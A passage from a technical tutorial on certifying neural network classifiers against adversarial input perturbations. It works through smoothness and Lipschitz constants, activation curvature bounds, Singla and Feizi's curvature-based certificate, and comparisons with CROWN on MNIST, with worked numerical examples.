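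The formula explains why using more draws at prediction time barely changed a Bayesian neural network's accuracy under attack. Däubener and Fischer attacked such a network, which has random weights, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Its accuracy under attack was 35.8% with one draw per prediction and 36.5% with 100. More draws at prediction time reduce the angle, which helps the attacker, but they also shorten the averaged gradient, so the product g cos α stayed about the same.

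For smooth scores, their condition becomes

m/(g cos α + L‖δ‖/2) > ‖δ‖,

where L limits how fast each score's gradient changes. This condition is only sufficient. They point out that a long step can cross a rival's region and end up back in the original class. The earlier ball shows how. A step of length 9 from the input through the centre comes out on the far side, at distance 4 from the centre, where the margin is positive again at 3.5. The rival wins only between distances 2 and 8. To prove that a fixed δ changes the prediction, we therefore have to evaluate the upper bound at the full length of δ:

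m − g‖δ‖ cos α + β‖δ‖²/2 < 0.

Shorter steps can't be used here, although they strengthen the test for a whole ball.

The term L‖δ‖/2 in the published condition appears to be too small by a factor of two. L is defined for a single class score, so the margin's constant is 2L, but the proof uses L to bound the margin's remainder. A one-dimensional example confirms the problem. Let the scores be 1 − 0.1x − x²/2 for the predicted class and x²/2 for the rival, with the input at x = 0. Each score has L = 1, and the margin is 1 − 0.1x − x², so m = 1 and g = 0.1. For δ = 1.2, the left-hand side of the published condition is 1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 1.43. This exceeds 1.2, so the condition certifies the prediction, but the margin at 1.2 is −0.56, which means the prediction has changed. With L‖δ‖ in place of L‖δ‖/2, the left-hand side is 0.77 and the condition correctly fails. The published condition is valid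 if L is the constant for the margin.

The correction makes little difference to their experiments. On 100 test images from each data set, the share that met the smooth condition approached zero as the perturbations grew, and the corrected condition would be even harder to meet. The linear condition, which doesn't involve L, closely matched the measured accuracy for small perturbations.

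## Finding a valid smoothness constant

So far we have taken β as given, but for a trained network we have to derive it from the weights and how sharply the activation function bends. The result must be an upper bound on the network's curvature. Sampling inputs and taking the largest curvature found isn't enough, because the sample may miss an input with higher curvature, and a certificate that uses too small a β doesn't guarantee robustness. Overestimating β only reduces the certified radius. In the example network, a constant ten times too large still gives a radius of 0.128, a little over half of the 0.2305 that the exact constant gives.

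### How sharply an activation bends

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs σ(z), where σ is the activation function. The largest slope of σ is ρ, and the largest size of its second derivative is h. For tanh, with t = tanh(z), the slope is 1 − t² and the second derivative is −2t(1 − t²). The second derivative is largest in size at t = ±1/√3, where z = ±0.658, so h = 4/(3√3) = 0.770. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) satisfies tanh(z) = 2 sigmoid(2z) − 1, so the second derivative of tanh at z is 8 times that of the sigmoid at 2z, and h for the sigmoid is 0.770/8 = 0.0962. Singla and Feizi derive the same values, along with 0.25 for softplus, the function log(1 + eᶻ).

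| Activation | Largest slope ρ | Range of the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |
| sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.0962 to 0.0962 |
| softplus | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| ELU with α = 1 | 1 | 0 to 1, undefined at z = 0 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0, except at the kink |

ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, has no finite β because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead bound each unit above and below by quadratics inside a given ball, which gives a quadratic lower bound on the margin there.

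ELU equals z for positive z and α(eᶻ − 1) for negative z. Entesari and colleagues use it to show that β can exist even if the second derivative is missing at some points, since their method compares gradients and doesn't need a Hessian. ELU has a valid β for α = 1, because its slope is then continuous and changes at a rate of at most 1. For any other positive α, the slope jumps from α to 1 at zero, so ELU has no valid β, for the same reason as ReLU.

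A common remedy is to replace ReLU with a sharpened softplus, log(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k, which approaches ReLU as k grows. Its second derivative peaks at k/4, and its greatest distance from ReLU, at z = 0, is 0.693/k. At k = 10 these are 2.5 and 0.069, and at k = 100 they are 25 and 0.0069. Making the approximation ten times closer therefore makes the maximum second derivative ten times larger, so a network can't get arbitrarily close to ReLU and keep a useful β.

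### One hidden layer

Singla and Feizi call a network with one hidden layer a two-layer network, counting the output weights as a layer. Its margin over one rival is

m(x) = constant + Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ·x + bₖ),

where wₖ holds the input weights of hidden unit k, and aₖ is the unit's weight in the predicted class's score minus its weight in the rival's. Differentiating twice gives the Hessian

∇²m(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ″(zₖ) wₖwₖᵀ, with zₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ.

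For any unit direction v, vᵀwₖwₖᵀv = (wₖ·v)², which is never negative. The input x affects the Hessian only through the numbers σ″(zₖ), whose range we know. To get a matrix P that bounds the Hessian from above, we replace σ″(zₖ) with its largest possible value when aₖ is positive and its smallest when aₖ is negative. Swapping the two choices gives a matrix N that bounds the Hessian from below. At every input, the margin's second derivative along v then lies between vᵀNv and vᵀPv.

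The largest eigenvalue of P is a valid μ, the upward constant that an attack certificate needs. The smallest eigenvalue of N, with its sign reversed, is a valid γ, the downward constant that a robustness certificate needs. The larger of the two is a valid β. Power iteration finds these eigenvalues with little compute. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it until its direction converges to that of the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude. For softplus, μ and γ can differ a great deal, because only units with a negative aₖ can give the margin downward curvature.

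In the example network, the hidden units have w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), with output weights 1 and −0.5. The matrices are diagonal:

P = diag(0.770 × 4 × 1, 0.770 × 1 × 0.5) = diag(3.079, 0.385), and N = −P.

Hence β = 3.079. The margin really does bend this sharply, at x₁ = ±0.329, so no smaller global constant is valid.

The matrix bound is usually looser than this because it allows every unit to reach its largest second derivative at the same input. For example, in the one-dimensional margin tanh(x) − tanh(x − 0.1), the second derivatives of the two tanh terms nearly cancel, so the margin's second derivative never exceeds 0.2 in absolute value. The matrix bound instead adds the maximum for each unit, which gives 2 × 0.770 = 1.54.

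### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, a unit's weighted sum z is itself a curved function of the input. The chain rule gives the second derivative of the unit's output as

∇²σ(z) = σ″(z) ∇z∇zᵀ + σ′(z) ∇²z.

The first term is the unit's own bending, and the second passes on the bending of earlier layers. Singla and Feizi apply this repeatedly until they reach the input. Each hidden unit then contributes its own bending exactly once, and the Hessian of the margin becomes a sum over hidden layers l:

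∇²m = Σₗ Bₗᵀ diag(cₗ) Bₗ.

Bₗ is the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) of the layer's weighted sums with respect to the input. The vector cₗ has one entry per unit, equal to σ″ at the unit's weighted sum times the derivative of the margin with respect to the unit's output. So a layer's contribution depends on how strongly the input affects its weighted sums, how curved the activation function is at those sums, and how strongly the layer's outputs affect the margin.

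Bounding the pieces separately gives a constant that doesn't depend on x. Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The norm of Bₗ is then at most rₗ, where

r₁ = ‖W₁‖ and rₗ = ρ‖Wₗ‖rₗ₋₁.

For the derivative of the margin with respect to the units of layer l, start from the absolute values of the output weights aₖ. Then work backwards, multiplying by the absolute values of each weight matrix and by ρ, and call the largest entry at layer l Sₗ. The bound is

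β ≤ h Σₗ rₗ² Sₗ.

The table shows how the bound grows with depth for a chain of tanh units, one per layer, when all weights, including the output weight, are 1 and when they are all 2.

| Hidden layers | All weights 1 | All weights 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 37 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 172 |
| 5 | 3.85 | 3,055 |

Only part of this growth is real. With two hidden layers, the largest second derivative found by numerical search is 1.04 for weights of 1 and 26.6 for weights of 2, against bounds of 1.54 and 37. The bound is too large partly because it multiplies tanh's largest slope by its largest second derivative, even though tanh is steepest at z = 0, where its second derivative is zero. In wide networks, the absolute values in Sₗ add to the excess because they remove all cancellation between positive and negative weights.

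Errors in ρ compound in the same way. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier literature lists the sigmoid's largest slope as 1, when the exact value is 1/4. The old value still gives a valid curvature bound, but for a chain of three sigmoid units with weights of 1, that bound is 37 times larger than the one from 1/4.

Singla and Feizi compared the bound with the largest curvature they could find at test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. The gap widened sharply as they added layers. For networks with standard training, the average certified radius against the runner-up class fell from 0.485 with one hidden layer to 0.069 with two and 0.0045 with three. Part of the drop from one layer to two comes from a change of method, since they used the tighter matrices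 P and N only for a single hidden layer.

CROWN, an older method that works from bounds on each unit's slope, certified an average radius of 0.195 on the deepest network, 43 times the curvature certificate's average. The curvature certificate's collapse with depth is therefore mostly a failure of the certificate rather than a sign of fragile networks. With the bound penalised during training, the average curvature certificate stayed above 0.8 at all three depths.

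### Composing two functions

Entesari and colleagues get their bound from a rule about composed functions. Suppose an inner map φ feeds an outer map ψ, so that the whole is h(x) = ψ(φ(x)). By the chain rule its Jacobian is Dψ(φ(x)) Dφ(x). To compare it at two inputs x and y, add and subtract Dψ(φ(x)) Dφ(y):

Dh(x) − Dh(y) = Dψ(φ(x)) [Dφ(x) − Dφ(y)] + [Dψ(φ(x)) − Dψ(φ(y))] Dφ(y).

Let K and β be the Lipschitz and smoothness constants of each map in the Euclidean norm. In the first term, Dψ has norm at most K_ψ and the bracket is at most β_φ‖x − y‖. In the second, the points φ(x) and φ(y) are at most K_φ‖x − y‖ apart, so the bracket is at most β_ψK_φ‖x − y‖, and Dφ(y) contributes another factor K_φ. Therefore

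β_h ≤ K_ψ β_φ + β_ψ K_φ².

The smoothness constant of a composition is bounded by the sum of two terms. The first is the outer map's Lipschitz constant times the smoothness constant of the inner map φ, and the second is the outer map's smoothness constant times the square of φ's Lipschitz constant. For non-Euclidean norms, the square becomes a product of two Lipschitz constants of φ, one measured in the perturbation norm and one in its dual.

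The algorithm applies this rule one layer at a time:

1. Start with the identity map, for which K = 1 and β = 0.
2. For the next layer, σ(Wx + b), compute its own constants. Its Lipschitz constant is at most ρ‖W‖, and its smoothness constant is at most h‖W‖ times the length of the longest row of W.
3. Update β for the network so far: multiply the old β by the layer's Lipschitz constant, and add the layer's smoothness constant times the square of the old K.
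4. Update K for the network so far, and go on to the next layer.

For the chain of tanh units with weights of 2, K = 2 and β = 3.08 after the first layer. After the second, K = 4 and β = 2 × 3.08 + 3.08 × 2² = 18.5. The output weight doubles β to 37. Here the rule agrees exactly with Singla and Feizi's bound.

Step 4 offers the most room for improvement. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants is valid but crude, so Entesari and colleagues use a method called LipLT. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so tanh(z) is z/2 plus a remainder whose slope lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Splitting every unit this way separates out a purely linear path through the network, whose weight matrices we can multiply together before taking a norm. With two layers the result works out to

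K ≤ ¾‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ¼‖W₂W₁‖.

If the second layer responds only weakly to the directions in which the first layer stretches its input, ‖W₂W₁‖ is small and K falls by up to a quarter. The reduction increases with depth, and step 3 squares it.

The rule also covers architectures that are awkward for the Hessian formula. A residual layer adds a linear function of its input to its output. The Jacobian of this linear part is constant, so it cancels when the layer's Jacobians at two points are compared, and the shortcut adds nothing to the layer's own β. Singla and Feizi note that their formula applies to convolutional layers once the convolution is written as a matrix. Entesari and colleagues object that this would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and compute the norms directly from the convolution. They also used each curvature bound in Singla and Feizi's certificate on a six-layer MNIST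 network trained for low curvature, and the composition rule gave larger radii.

The composition rule doesn't always give the tighter bound. In the example network, the hidden layer has β = 3.079 and the output weights (1, −0.5) have length 1.118, so composing them gives 3.442. That is 12% too high and lowers the certified radius from 0.2305 to 0.2265. The excess arises because the rule multiplies by the length of the whole output weight vector, although the sharply bending unit has an output weight of only 1. For the Euclidean norm, Entesari and colleagues refine the rule by writing the Jacobian as one long vector, which keeps each unit's input and output weights together and brings the constant back to 3.079.

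Growth with depth largely disappears if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that no layer can stretch distances. Then K stays at 1, and β is at most the sum of the layers' own constants, as in the middle column of the earlier table. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses such layers in a network used to prove that a controlled system is stable. It also bounds the Hessian by sums over layers, with every Jacobian between layers bounded by 1, and then bounds the third derivative. For general smooth networks, Entesari and Fazlyab propagate a bound on the Hessian's rate of change, which is the constant L of the cubic certificate, and believe theirs is the first tractable method for this. L grows faster with depth than β does, because a layer's own contribution to L is multiplied by K³ and its contribution to β by K².

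### Anchoring one point at the input

The anchored constants mentioned earlier fix one of the two points at the input x and take the worst case over the other. For tanh itself, the global Lipschitz constant is 1, but Entesari and colleagues show that the constant anchored at 2 is below 0.582. This means that any straight line from the point on the curve at 2 to another point on the curve has a slope below 0.582.

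The same can be done for the slope of tanh, which is what matters for β. Its global constant is 0.770. Anchored at z = 0, the constant is 0.583, and at z = 2 it is 0.497, which is 35% below the global constant. The anchored values have no closed form, so Entesari and colleagues precompute them numerically on a grid and look them up when needed. A strict proof requires rounding up the values between grid points.

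The composition rule becomes

β_h(x) ≤ K_ψ β_φ(x) + ‖Dφ(x)‖ β_ψ(φ(x)) K_φ(x),

where (x) marks a constant anchored at x. One of the two factors K_φ has become the norm of the actual Jacobian at the input, which we can simply compute. The outer Lipschitz constant K_ψ stays global, because the proof evaluates that derivative at the perturbed input.

Entesari and colleagues trained fully connected networks of several depths on MNIST and averaged the anchored constants over the test images. They describe the improvement over the global constants as significant, but plot the results without stating a percentage. But an anchored constant must be recomputed for every input, whereas a global β is computed once per network and pair of classes.

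Anchoring barely helps in the example network. It lowers the constant from 3.079 to 3.038 and raises the certified radius from 0.2305 to 0.2309. The gain is small because the input, at x₁ = 0.25, is close to the sharpest bend, at x₁ = 0.329. At x₁ = 0, the anchored constant would be 2.33.

### Constants that hold only nearby

We can also restrict the other point to a ball of radius R around the input. This is easy with one hidden layer, because the weighted sum zₖ changes by at most ‖wₖ‖R within the ball. We take the range of σ″ over the interval of values zₖ can take, instead of over the whole line, and build P and N as before.

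The example network's upward constant of 0.942 comes from its first unit. Within distance 0.31 of the input, that unit's weighted sum 2x₁ stays between −0.12 and 1.12. Since tanh bends upward only for negative z, its second derivative is largest at z = −0.12, where it equals 0.2354. Multiplying by the squared weight, 2², gives 0.942. The second unit contributes at most 0.273 in its own coordinate, so the largest eigenvalue of P is 0.942. An attack proof requires only a bound along the step, where the upward curvature is at most 0.662 up to distance 0.31. Using that value lowers the attack certificate from 0.307 to 0.298.

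A bound that holds only within R can certify a radius of at most R, and an attack step based on it must not be longer than R. Suppose a one-dimensional margin is 1 − x up to x = 0.5 and then bends downward with a second derivative of −10. Within R = 0.5 the local constant is 0, so the formula returns a certified radius of 1, but the true radius is 0.732. Capping the certified radius at R gives a valid value of 0.5, which is still better than the 0.358 from the global constant of 10.

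The simplest safe procedure is to pick a radius R, compute β over the ball of that radius, and check whether m − gR − βR²/2 is positive. If it is, R is certified, and you can then try a larger R.

Singla and Feizi iterate instead. They take the certificate from the global constant as R, recompute the curvature inside the ball of radius R, take the resulting radius as the next R, and repeat this five times. With the closed-form certificate, this kind of iteration may not converge. The first round gives a radius larger than the ball used to compute the curvature, so the rule doesn't allow it. The second round uses that larger ball and gives a valid radius, but the third gives one that is too large again. For the margin above, the radii alternate between 1 and 0.358 forever. If the sequence converges, its limit is valid, and one last check over the final ball would confirm it.

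The paper reports that local constants raised the average radius from 0.501 to 0.585 on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and standard training. When training included a penalty on curvature, the gain shrank to about 2%. The direct extension to deeper networks gave no significant improvement, and the paper omits those results.

There is a sound way to go past R without starting again. The gradient norm is at most g + β_R R at the edge of the ball, where β_R is the local constant, and it grows no faster than the global β after that. For r > R, the margin therefore falls by at most

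gr + β_R(Rr − R²/2) + β(r − R)²/2.

Setting this equal to m in the one-dimensional example gives 0.732, the exact radius. In the two-input network, however, a local constant doesn't improve the Euclidean robustness certificate, because the sharpest bend is only 0.079 from the input, well inside any ball worth certifying.

### From scores to margins, and from ℓ2 to ℓ∞

We have to double a smoothness constant for a single class score before using it for a margin. If the constant is for the Jacobian of the whole score vector, in the Euclidean norm, the factor is √2 instead, because the margin is the dot product of the score vector with a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1, which has length √2.

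Bounding the margin directly avoids both factors and is usually better. In the formulas for β, this only means using the difference between two rows of output weights. Suppose a hidden unit has weight 1 in the predicted class's score and 0.9 in the rival's. Bounding the two scores separately counts the unit's curvature with weight 1.9, although its weight in the margin is only 0.1.

Changing the norm can require a far larger correction. An ℓ2 constant is safe in an ℓ∞ certificate if we multiply it by the number of inputs, n, and in the worst case no smaller factor works. For example, the margin β(x₁ + … + xₙ)²/(2n) has an ℓ2 constant of β and an ℓ∞ constant of nβ, so using the ℓ2 constant unchanged would understate its curvature by a factor of n.

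A direct calculation can do much better than the worst case. For one hidden layer,

β∞ ≤ h Σₖ |aₖ| ‖wₖ‖₁².

In the example network this is 0.770 × (4 + 0.5) = 3.464, the value used for the ℓ∞ certificates, whereas doubling the ℓ2 constant would give 6.158. The advantage depends on the weights. If a unit has a nonzero weight on only one pixel, its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are equal, so using the ℓ1 norm does not increase its contribution. If a unit weights all 784 pixels equally, the squared ℓ1 norm is 784 times the squared ℓ2 norm, and for random Gaussian weights it is about 500 times.

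The curvature term grows with the number of inputs that can change. Entesari and Fazlyab consider boxes in which input i may change by up to its own limit dᵢ, which makes the curvature term β/2 times the sum of the dᵢ². If an attacker can change only ten pixels, each by up to r, the term is 10 times what it would be for one pixel, however large the image is. Their cubic term grows faster, as n^1.5 when all n inputs can change, which is a factor of about 22,000 for 784 pixels.

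### Normalisation and attention layers

The bounds above cover networks built from weight matrices and activations. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, also contain normalisation and attention layers, whose curvature can be unbounded or extremely large.

A normalisation layer rescales a vector r of d numbers to a root-mean-square size of about 1 and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a study of what happens when weights are deleted from a pretrained model, bounds its second derivative in closed form by

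3Γτ³‖r‖/d + 3Γτ⁵‖r‖³/d², where τ = 1/√(‖r‖²/d + ε).

Γ is the largest learned factor, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With Γ = 1, d = 768 and ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 0.22 for a vector with root-mean-square size 1. It reaches about 5,800 for vectors close to zero, where a tiny change can reverse the rescaled output's direction. A global constant has to cover those vectors even if the network never produces them, so in practice a useful β for a normalised network has to be local. The paper evaluates its bound along a particular segment and presents the resulting constant as proof that the remainder is of second order, "not as a sharp numerical estimate of it".

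Attention replaces each token (a vector that stands for a piece of text or a patch of an image) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from inner products between tokens, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that sum to 1. Softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant, which Luo and colleagues prove is exactly 1/2, where earlier papers had used 1. Attention is harder to bound because it also multiplies tokens together.

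Take two one-number tokens, x and y, with all the learned weights equal to 1. The layer's output for the first token is

y + S(x² − xy)(x − y),

where S is the sigmoid. At x = 0 its derivative with respect to x is 1/2 + y²/4. This grows without limit as y grows, and so does its rate of change, y/2. The layer has neither a finite K nor a finite β over all inputs. Both exist once something bounds the size of the tokens, such as a fixed pixel range or a preceding normalisation layer, and they depend heavily on that size. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* also has a closed-form bound for attention, but for its Jacobian, which is a first derivative. That can supply a K for the composition rule, and the rule still needs a β for the attention layer.

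## Choosing between gradient, Lipschitz and optimisation-based certificates

A Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without a gradient or a smoothness constant. If a margin changes at a rate of at most K, it cannot reach zero within a distance of

m/K,

and with several rivals the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios. In the example network, the margin is steepest at the origin, where its gradient is (2, −0.5). This gives K = 2.062 and a certified radius of 0.462/2.062 = 0.224, slightly below the gradient certificate's 0.2305.

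The Lipschitz certificate assumes less than the gradient certificate, so it also works for ReLU networks. The available Lipschitz constant L is often for the whole vector of scores. Luo and colleagues prove that if L is defined using the ℓp norm for both inputs and scores, the Lipschitz constant of any margin is at most 2^(1−1/p) times L, which is √2 L for ℓ2 and 2L for ℓ∞. Using this bound, the certificate divides every margin by the same number, so the runner-up always limits the radius and no other class needs checking.

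A large margin guarantees little robustness unless K is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, the margin is 10.2 at the image itself but falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

Multiplying the layers' norms quickly gives a valid Lipschitz constant K, but it's usually loose. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, LipSDP gets tighter constants by solving a convex optimisation problem, and LipMIP finds the exact constant of a ReLU network over a bounded region, but both take far more computation. CLEVER, the method of *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scales better because it estimates a local constant from sampled gradients, but Luo and colleagues point out that this estimate isn't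 a formal certificate.

### The steepest slope nearby

Hein and Andriushchenko replace K with the largest gradient norm inside a ball of radius R around the input. Call it K(R). The prediction cannot change within a distance of

min(m/K(R), R),

with the usual cap at R for a bound that holds only inside the ball. As R grows, m/K(R) falls or stays the same, so the best choice of R is where the two terms are equal.

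They argue that a global constant suits robust classifiers badly. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp changes determine K even for inputs far from any boundary. For example, the margin tanh(10x) has a true radius of 1 at x = 1, but its slope at the boundary is 10, so m/K is only 0.1. The gradient certificate with the global β gives only 0.161, while the local Lipschitz certificate gives 0.828.

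For a network with one hidden layer, K(R) can be bounded by expanding the squared gradient norm into a sum over pairs of hidden units and bounding each unit's slope inside the ball. In experiments, the resulting constants were up to 8 times smaller than global ones. The technique also works for more layers in principle, but the computation grows rapidly because it has to treat almost every path through the network separately.

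In the example network, a local Lipschitz constant raises the certified radius only from 0.2242 to 0.2247, because the steepest point is 0.25 from the input, just outside the ball.

The local Lipschitz certificate and the gradient certificate start from the same fact: over a distance r, the margin falls by at most r times the average gradient norm along the path. Hein and Andriushchenko replace that average with the maximum over the ball. The gradient certificate uses the growth limit g + βt, whose average is g + βr/2. If g + βR is also the only available bound on K(R), their certificate becomes

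(√(g² + 4βm) − g)/(2β),

which is the gradient certificate for a smoothness constant twice as large. In the example network it is 0.203. So the local version is worth computing when we can bound the gradient over the ball directly, as in the tanh(10x) example, but not when the bound comes from β.

### When the gradient certificate is larger

To compare the gradient certificate with m/K, we can check whether the gradient certificate's lower bound on the margin is still non-negative at a distance of m/K. Substituting r = m/K into m − gr − βr²/2 and rearranging gives

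β ≤ 2K(K − g)/m.

For a single rival, the gradient certificate is at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate if and only if this condition holds. Entesari and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.2 that the condition is sufficient. With several rivals, let r₀ be the smallest mⱼ/Kⱼ. The condition is then that βⱼ ≤ 2(mⱼ − gⱼr₀)/r₀² for every rival j.

With m = 1, g = 2 and K = 3, the Lipschitz radius is 1/3 and the limit on β is 6. The gradient certificate is 0.414 at β = 2, exactly 1/3 at β = 6, and 0.232 at β = 20. In the example network, β is 3.079, which is below the limit of 3.67.

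The limit depends on K − g, the difference between the steepest slope anywhere and the slope at the input. If g = K, the margin is already falling as fast as it can, so knowing the gradient at the input doesn't help. Which certificate is better can therefore vary between inputs to the same network. One example is the chain of two tanh units with all weights equal to 2, which has K = 8 and a curvature bound of 37.

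| Input | m | g | Limit on β | Lipschitz radius | Gradient radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.751 | 6.60 | 29.7 | 0.0939 | 0.0907 | 0.1 |
| x = 0.5 | 1.819 | 0.58 | 65.3 | 0.227 | 0.298 | 0.5 |

At x = 0.5 both units are nearly saturated, so the margin is large and almost flat, which helps the gradient certificate even though β is loose. At x = 0.1 the slope is already close to its maximum, and the Lipschitz certificate is slightly better.

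Entesari and colleagues state their condition for constants anchored at the input, and anchoring can change the result. In the example network, anchoring each hidden unit separately lowers K from 2.062 to 1.951, which raises the Lipschitz radius to 0.2369. Anchoring β raises the gradient certificate only to 0.2309, so the Lipschitz certificate is larger when both constants are anchored.

### Using both constants together

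If K and β are both available, we can do better than taking the larger radius. At distance t from the input, the gradient norm is at most g + βt, and it is also at most K. The first limit is lower until t = (K − g)/β, and K is lower after that. Integrating the lower limit at each distance gives a certified radius of

m/K + (K − g)²/(2βK)

whenever the gradient certificate is larger than (K − g)/β. Otherwise the gradient norm cannot reach K within the certified radius, and the gradient certificate stands as it is.

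In the example network, g + βt reaches K at a distance of 0.134. The combined radius is 0.2242 + 0.0133 = 0.2375, larger than either certificate alone. The gradient certificate is the best possible from m, g and β, but the quadratic margin used to show this gets steeper without limit, so a finite K rules it out. The combined formula requires no extra computation beyond finding K.

### Searching for the nearest boundary point

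Singla and Feizi take a different approach, called the Curvature-based Robustness Certificate. They start from the exact problem of finding the point u on the decision boundary nearest to the input x:

minimise ½‖u − x‖² over all u with m(u) = 0.

For a neural network this is hard, since the boundary can have any shape and a search may settle on a point that is only locally nearest. They therefore drop the requirement that m(u) = 0 and add a multiple of the margin to the objective:

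d(η) = minimum over all u of [½‖u − x‖² + η m(u)].

This is the dual function of the problem, with multiplier η ≥ 0. Every value of d(η) gives a certificate. At the nearest boundary point the margin is zero, so the expression in brackets equals half the squared robust radius. The minimum over all u is at most that, so √(2d(η)) is at most the robust radius.

Computing d(η) still means minimising over every possible input, but a bound on the margin's curvature makes this easier. The second derivative of ½‖u − x‖² is 1 in every direction. If the margin's second derivative is never below −γ, the expression in brackets has a second derivative of at least 1 − ηγ, so it is convex for η up to 1/γ. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can find it. The remaining task is to find the η between 0 and 1/γ that maximises d(η).

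The slope of d(η) equals the margin at the minimising point u. At η = 0, u is the input x. As η increases, u moves away from x, and d(η) grows as long as the margin at u is positive. If η reaches 1/γ while the margin is still positive, the search stops with a valid lower bound. If the margin reaches zero first, u is on the boundary and d(η) = ½‖u − x‖². No boundary point can be closer than √(2d(η)), and u is at that distance, so u is the nearest boundary point.

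How restrictive is the limit on η? At the minimum, u − x = −η∇m(u), so the distance travelled is η times the gradient norm at u. The search therefore reaches the boundary in time if

γ × (robust radius) ≤ gradient norm at the nearest boundary point.

Exactness is less likely when the boundary is far away, when the margin is shallow where it crosses zero, or when γ is a large overestimate.

The example network easily meets the condition, since γ times the radius is 3.079 × 0.2425 = 0.747 and the gradient norm at the nearest boundary point is 2.059. The method returns the true radius of 0.2425, and would do so for any valid γ up to 8.49, at which the closed form would give only 0.189.

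### Comparison with the closed form

The optimisation can't give a smaller radius than the closed form for the same γ. Let r be the closed-form radius, so that m − gr − γr²/2 = 0, and set η = r/(g + γr), which is within the permitted range. At any point u at distance t from the input, the margin is at least m − gt − γt²/2, so the expression in brackets is at least

½t² + η(m − gt − γt²/2).

With this η, the minimum over t is ½r², attained at t = r, where the second term vanishes. Hence d(η) ≥ ½r², and the best multiplier gives a bound at least as large. The closed form assumes that the margin falls as quickly as m, g and γ allow, whereas the optimisation uses the actual margin at every point where it is evaluated.

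This guarantee applies to √(2d(η)), but Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance ‖u − x‖. The two are equal when u is on the boundary; otherwise, the distance is still a valid certificate but can be smaller than the closed form. For example, if the margin is the linear function 1 − x, evaluated at x = 0, and the only known curvature bound is γ = 4, the search stops at η = 1/4 with u = 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. The closed form gives 0.5, √(2d(η)) gives 0.661, and the true radius is 1.

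The difference gets worse as the curvature bound gets looser. For very large γ, the distance is close to g/γ, while √(2d(η)) is close to √(2m/γ). Making γ 100 times larger therefore divides the distance by about 100 but √(2d(η)) by only about 10.

Stopping the solver early can also make the certificate invalid, because d(η) is a minimum and an unfinished descent gives a value that is too high, and possibly a radius larger than the true one. When η is below 1/γ, the excess in the value is at most e²/(2(1 − ηγ)), where e is the length of the gradient when the descent stops. Subtracting this bound from the computed value keeps the certificate valid.

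### Exact radii on MNIST

Singla and Feizi counted how often the search ended on the boundary for MNIST test images in two kinds of sigmoid network, those with standard training and those trained with a penalty on the curvature bound.

| Hidden layers | Exact, standard training | Exact, curvature penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24% | 44.17% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 22.59% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 19.53% |

With standard training, the method almost never finds the exact radius. As a result, if Singla and Feizi computed the average radii reported earlier for such networks as ‖u − x‖, in line with their definition, those averages are probably smaller than the method could have proved, especially for the deeper networks.

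The exact results cover only the runner-up class. To get the exact robust radius from one, we have to show that no other class is closer. We can rule out another class without solving its problem exactly, by using any certificate, including the closed form, to prove that it can't win within the exact distance to the runner-up.

A related version of the method fixes a radius ρ and looks for the lowest margin within it. The dual problem is convex once the multiplier is at least γ, and if the solution lies on the surface of the ball, its margin is provably the lowest inside. For ρ = 0.5, the solution lay on the surface for every test image on all three penalised networks. With standard training, it did so for 5.05% of images with one hidden layer and for none with two or three. When the lowest margin is exact, its sign shows whether the runner-up class can win within that radius, so the method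 could decide this for every test image on the penalised networks at ρ = 0.5.

### Curvature against linear bounds

CROWN places a straight line above and below each unit's activation over the range of values the unit can take, and combines the lines into linear bounds on the margin. It doesn't need a bound on the network's second derivatives. The table gives Singla and Feizi's full comparison with CROWN, as average certified radii for the runner-up class on 150 correctly classified images. The penalty here was weaker than for the deeper networks in the previous table.

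| Hidden layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature-based certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | standard | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 1 | curvature penalised | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 2 | standard | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 2 | curvature penalised | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 3 | standard | 0.195 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | curvature penalised | 0.406 | 1.053 |

CROWN is clearly the better choice for a network with several hidden layers that wasn't trained for low curvature. The penalised rows favour the curvature certificate by design, since the penalty reduces the bound that certificate uses. They show which certificate to use on a network trained with the penalty, but not whether curvature training gives larger radii than training for CROWN would. The penalty also improved CROWN's radii.

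### Cost and assumptions

The table lines up the certificates for the example network with Euclidean perturbations. The true radius is 0.2425.

| Certificate | Radius | What it needs | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, m/K | 0.2242 | K | one run of the network |
| Local Lipschitz | 0.2247 | a bound on the slope over a ball | a new bound for each ball tried |
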